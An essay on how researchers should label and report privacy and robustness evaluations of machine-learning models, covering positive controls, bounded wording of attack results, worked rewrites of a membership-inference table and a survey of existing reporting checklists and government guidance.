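One control isn't enough to estimate a test's detection rate well. If a test detects the only flawed model that researchers try, its true detection rate could be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. That lower limit rises to 74% if the test detects ten out of ten, and to 90% if it detects 30 out of 30. OpenUnlearning's set of 30 models with known facts and 30 without is therefore large enough to be useful.

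This rule would have caught the attack in *PrivUn* that barely worked even before unlearning. But the controls have to resemble the failures that matter, because a test that can detect when a model has forgotten nothing may still miss when it has forgotten only half of what it should.

### Word a failed attack as a bound

"The model resists membership inference" should become "this attack identified 2% of members, and a stronger one may identify more". The second sentence is less impressive, but it stays true even if a later attack identifies more members.

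A confidence interval for an attack's success rate allows for luck in the choice of requests, but it gives no information about other attacks. If an attack fails on all of 300 randomly chosen requests, its true success rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1% (the 95% limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/300}$). A paper that printed "0% (95% confidence interval: 0–1%)" under the heading "robustness" could make a weak test look more conclusive than it would without the interval, because readers can easily mistake the interval for a limit on all attacks.

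The wording should also state which risk the number bounds. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on risk in deployment, with a safety margin on top. But in their own example, the benchmark failure rate for sexual content was 17.4%, while they estimated that only about 1% of real queries would produce such an answer, because most users never ask for one. An attack result bounds what the best attacker could achieve under the test's conditions, not how often ordinary use causes harm.

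### Reserve "adaptive", "worst-case" and "guarantee"

These three words have fairly precise meanings, so each can have a condition attached:

| Word | Condition for using it | What to write otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Somebody designed or tuned the attack against this defence, and the paper explains how | "An attack designed for another defence" |
| Worst-case | A proof or an exhaustive search covers every attacker in the threat model | "Highest of nine attacks" |
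| Guarantee | The proof covers the procedure that the code ran | "Epsilon if we had used Poisson subsampling" |

The first condition would have exposed the image-classifier defences that researchers had tested with someone else's adaptive attack. The second would rename TamperBench's "worst-case" score without changing its numbers. The third would have stopped developers from reporting a Poisson epsilon for shuffled training, because few would want to publish the replacement.

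An attack can qualify as "adaptive" and still be weak, so researchers should also report the static result and treat the higher of the two success rates as the bound. People may still adopt a test that has a modest name. Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a "minimal test", and it became the standard test.

### One table entry, rewritten

Suppose a paper proposes an unlearning method, X, and tests it by removing 1,000 random pictures from an image classifier's training data. All the numbers here are invented. The original table has this entry:

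| Method | Test accuracy ↑ | MIA ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| X | 92.1% | 0.97 |

The abstract says that X "achieves near-perfect privacy". Under the five rules, the "MIA" entry would become:

| Test | Before unlearning | Retrained baseline | Method X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten pictures labelled non-members by one confidence threshold (1,000 pictures, no extra models, closest to baseline is best) | 9% | 14% | 97% |
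| Forgotten pictures found at 1% false positives (500 most exposed pictures, a separate rule for each, 128 extra models, lower bound) | 62% | 1% | 19% |

The 0.97 is still reported, but it now suggests a problem. A retrained model would score 14%, so X has probably made the forgotten pictures stand out. The second row confirms that an attacker can exploit this. The 62% is the positive control, which shows that the attack works on a model that has unlearned nothing. After unlearning, the attack found 95 of the 500 most exposed pictures. Allowing only for sampling error, the rate is between about 16% and 22%.

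The researchers could then write in the abstract that X reduced the share of exposed pictures an attacker found from 62% to 19%. That is an improvement, and readers could decide whether it is enough. If the researchers couldn't run the second test, they could keep the row and write "not run" in it.

### What existing checklists cover

Adversarial robustness research has had similar rules since 2019, when Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The paper advised researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. It also recommended positive controls, which check that an attack is working, for example by confirming that it succeeds more often when it is allowed to change the image more. These guidelines were voluntary and covered only that research area.

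Conference checklists reach many more researchers but are less demanding. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a checklist with questions about limitations, error bars and computing resources, but none about an attacker. Researchers could answer every question honestly and still report the result of a single loss-threshold test as "MIA" (membership inference attack).

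McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the most detailed reporting standard for AI companies. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, developers should describe the relevant threat model, the safeguards that were active during the test and how they drew out the model's abilities. They should also state what results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and give a human baseline or explain why they have none.

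STREAM comes close to requiring reports to describe the attacker, but its threat model covers how somebody might misuse the model, not what the testers did to get past its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues also say that the standard assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the test itself. In one of their examples, OpenAI's report on its o3 model used the name of a published benchmark, ProtocolQA, for a version with open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones. This made the test harder, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ProtocolQA scores.

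Government guidance is newer and mostly covers tests without an attacker. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced voluntary draft guidance for language-model benchmarks in January 2026. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends that evaluators document whether a benchmark measures the intended property directly or only through a proxy, report uncertainty, and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark's scope. NIST also asked which terms the field should standardise, and "adaptive" and "worst-case" would be natural ones to define.

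In July, ten governments and government bodies used the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) to build on the draft. The document says evaluators should report the metric, how they combined repeated attempts, whether safeguards were on and any jailbreaks they tried. It recommends "worst-case statistics for risk assessment" but doesn't define them. It also excludes red teaming and safeguard testing, where metrics named after stronger tests do the most harm.

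NIST has since published another draft, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until 22 February. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

Of these instruments, only the 2019 guidelines clearly require researchers to specify the attacker behind an attack result.

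Little is known about how well people comply with reporting rules. By 2020, nearly every new image-classifier defence came with an adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all 13 they chose. The guidelines may have encouraged researchers to run such tests without making the tests strong. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The companies wrote them before STREAM was published, so the comparison provides a baseline but can't show whether the standard changed anything. The two large reviews of benchmarks also provide baselines. Repeating them in a few years could show whether the share of papers with statistical tests had risen from 16%.

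### Cost, comparability and rote answers

The rules require researchers to name the test they ran accurately, not to run the strongest test. This answers the most practical objection, that only large companies could follow the rules because a strong membership inference attack can need hundreds of trained models. Changing a label or rewording a claim needs no computation. A retrained baseline takes one more training run, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a model that cost 100 million dollars. The developer of the larger model can write "no retrained baseline" and make a narrower claim, or run the full test on a smaller model and include that model's size in the label.

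Renaming a metric doesn't change its numbers, so researchers who worry about comparing their results with older papers can keep the old name in brackets, as in "non-member labels from one confidence threshold (MIA-Efficacy)". They can also put older scores in the same column if they come from the same calculation. If the calculations differ, the shared heading was already misleading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends software-style version numbers for evaluations, with a new major version for any significant change in design. Readers would then know not to compare scores on "ProtocolQA 2.0" with scores on 1.0.

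Rote answers are a harder problem. Popovic and colleagues found researchers treating a list of warning signs as proof that a defence was sound, and Yu and colleagues worry that companies could use their proposals for "compliance theater". Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every skipped item. That helps a careful reader, but a hurried author can still fill in the appendix quickly and by rote.

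A label is somewhat harder to fake, because it is a specific claim about the number next to it. If a column is labeled "128 extra models" and the code trains none, anyone can point out the error. Authors could still copy labels from earlier papers, as they copied "MIA". Conferences could discourage this by checking a few labels against the code in a random sample of accepted papers.

Another reason for companies to leave out details is that a full description of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. A test's label needs much less detail than a description of the attack. For example, "best of 50 tries by a person who knew the safeguard's design" gives an attacker nothing useful.

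### What to ask in ten minutes

A reviewer with ten minutes can't rerun an attack or read all the code. They can find the strongest safety claim in the abstract, locate the number that supports it, and ask the authors four questions:

1. What exactly does the code compute for one record or one request?
2. What would a retrained or undefended model score on the same test?
3. Which known failure has this test detected, in this setting?
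4. How many tries did the attacker have, and did anyone tune the attack to this defence?

The first question matters most, and its answer is often in the paper's methods section. The reviewer can replace the metric's name in the abstract with that answer. For example, "Method X achieves near-perfect privacy" would become "one confidence threshold labels 97% of the forgotten pictures as non-members". If the paper's conclusion no longer follows, the paper needs a stronger test or a narrower claim.
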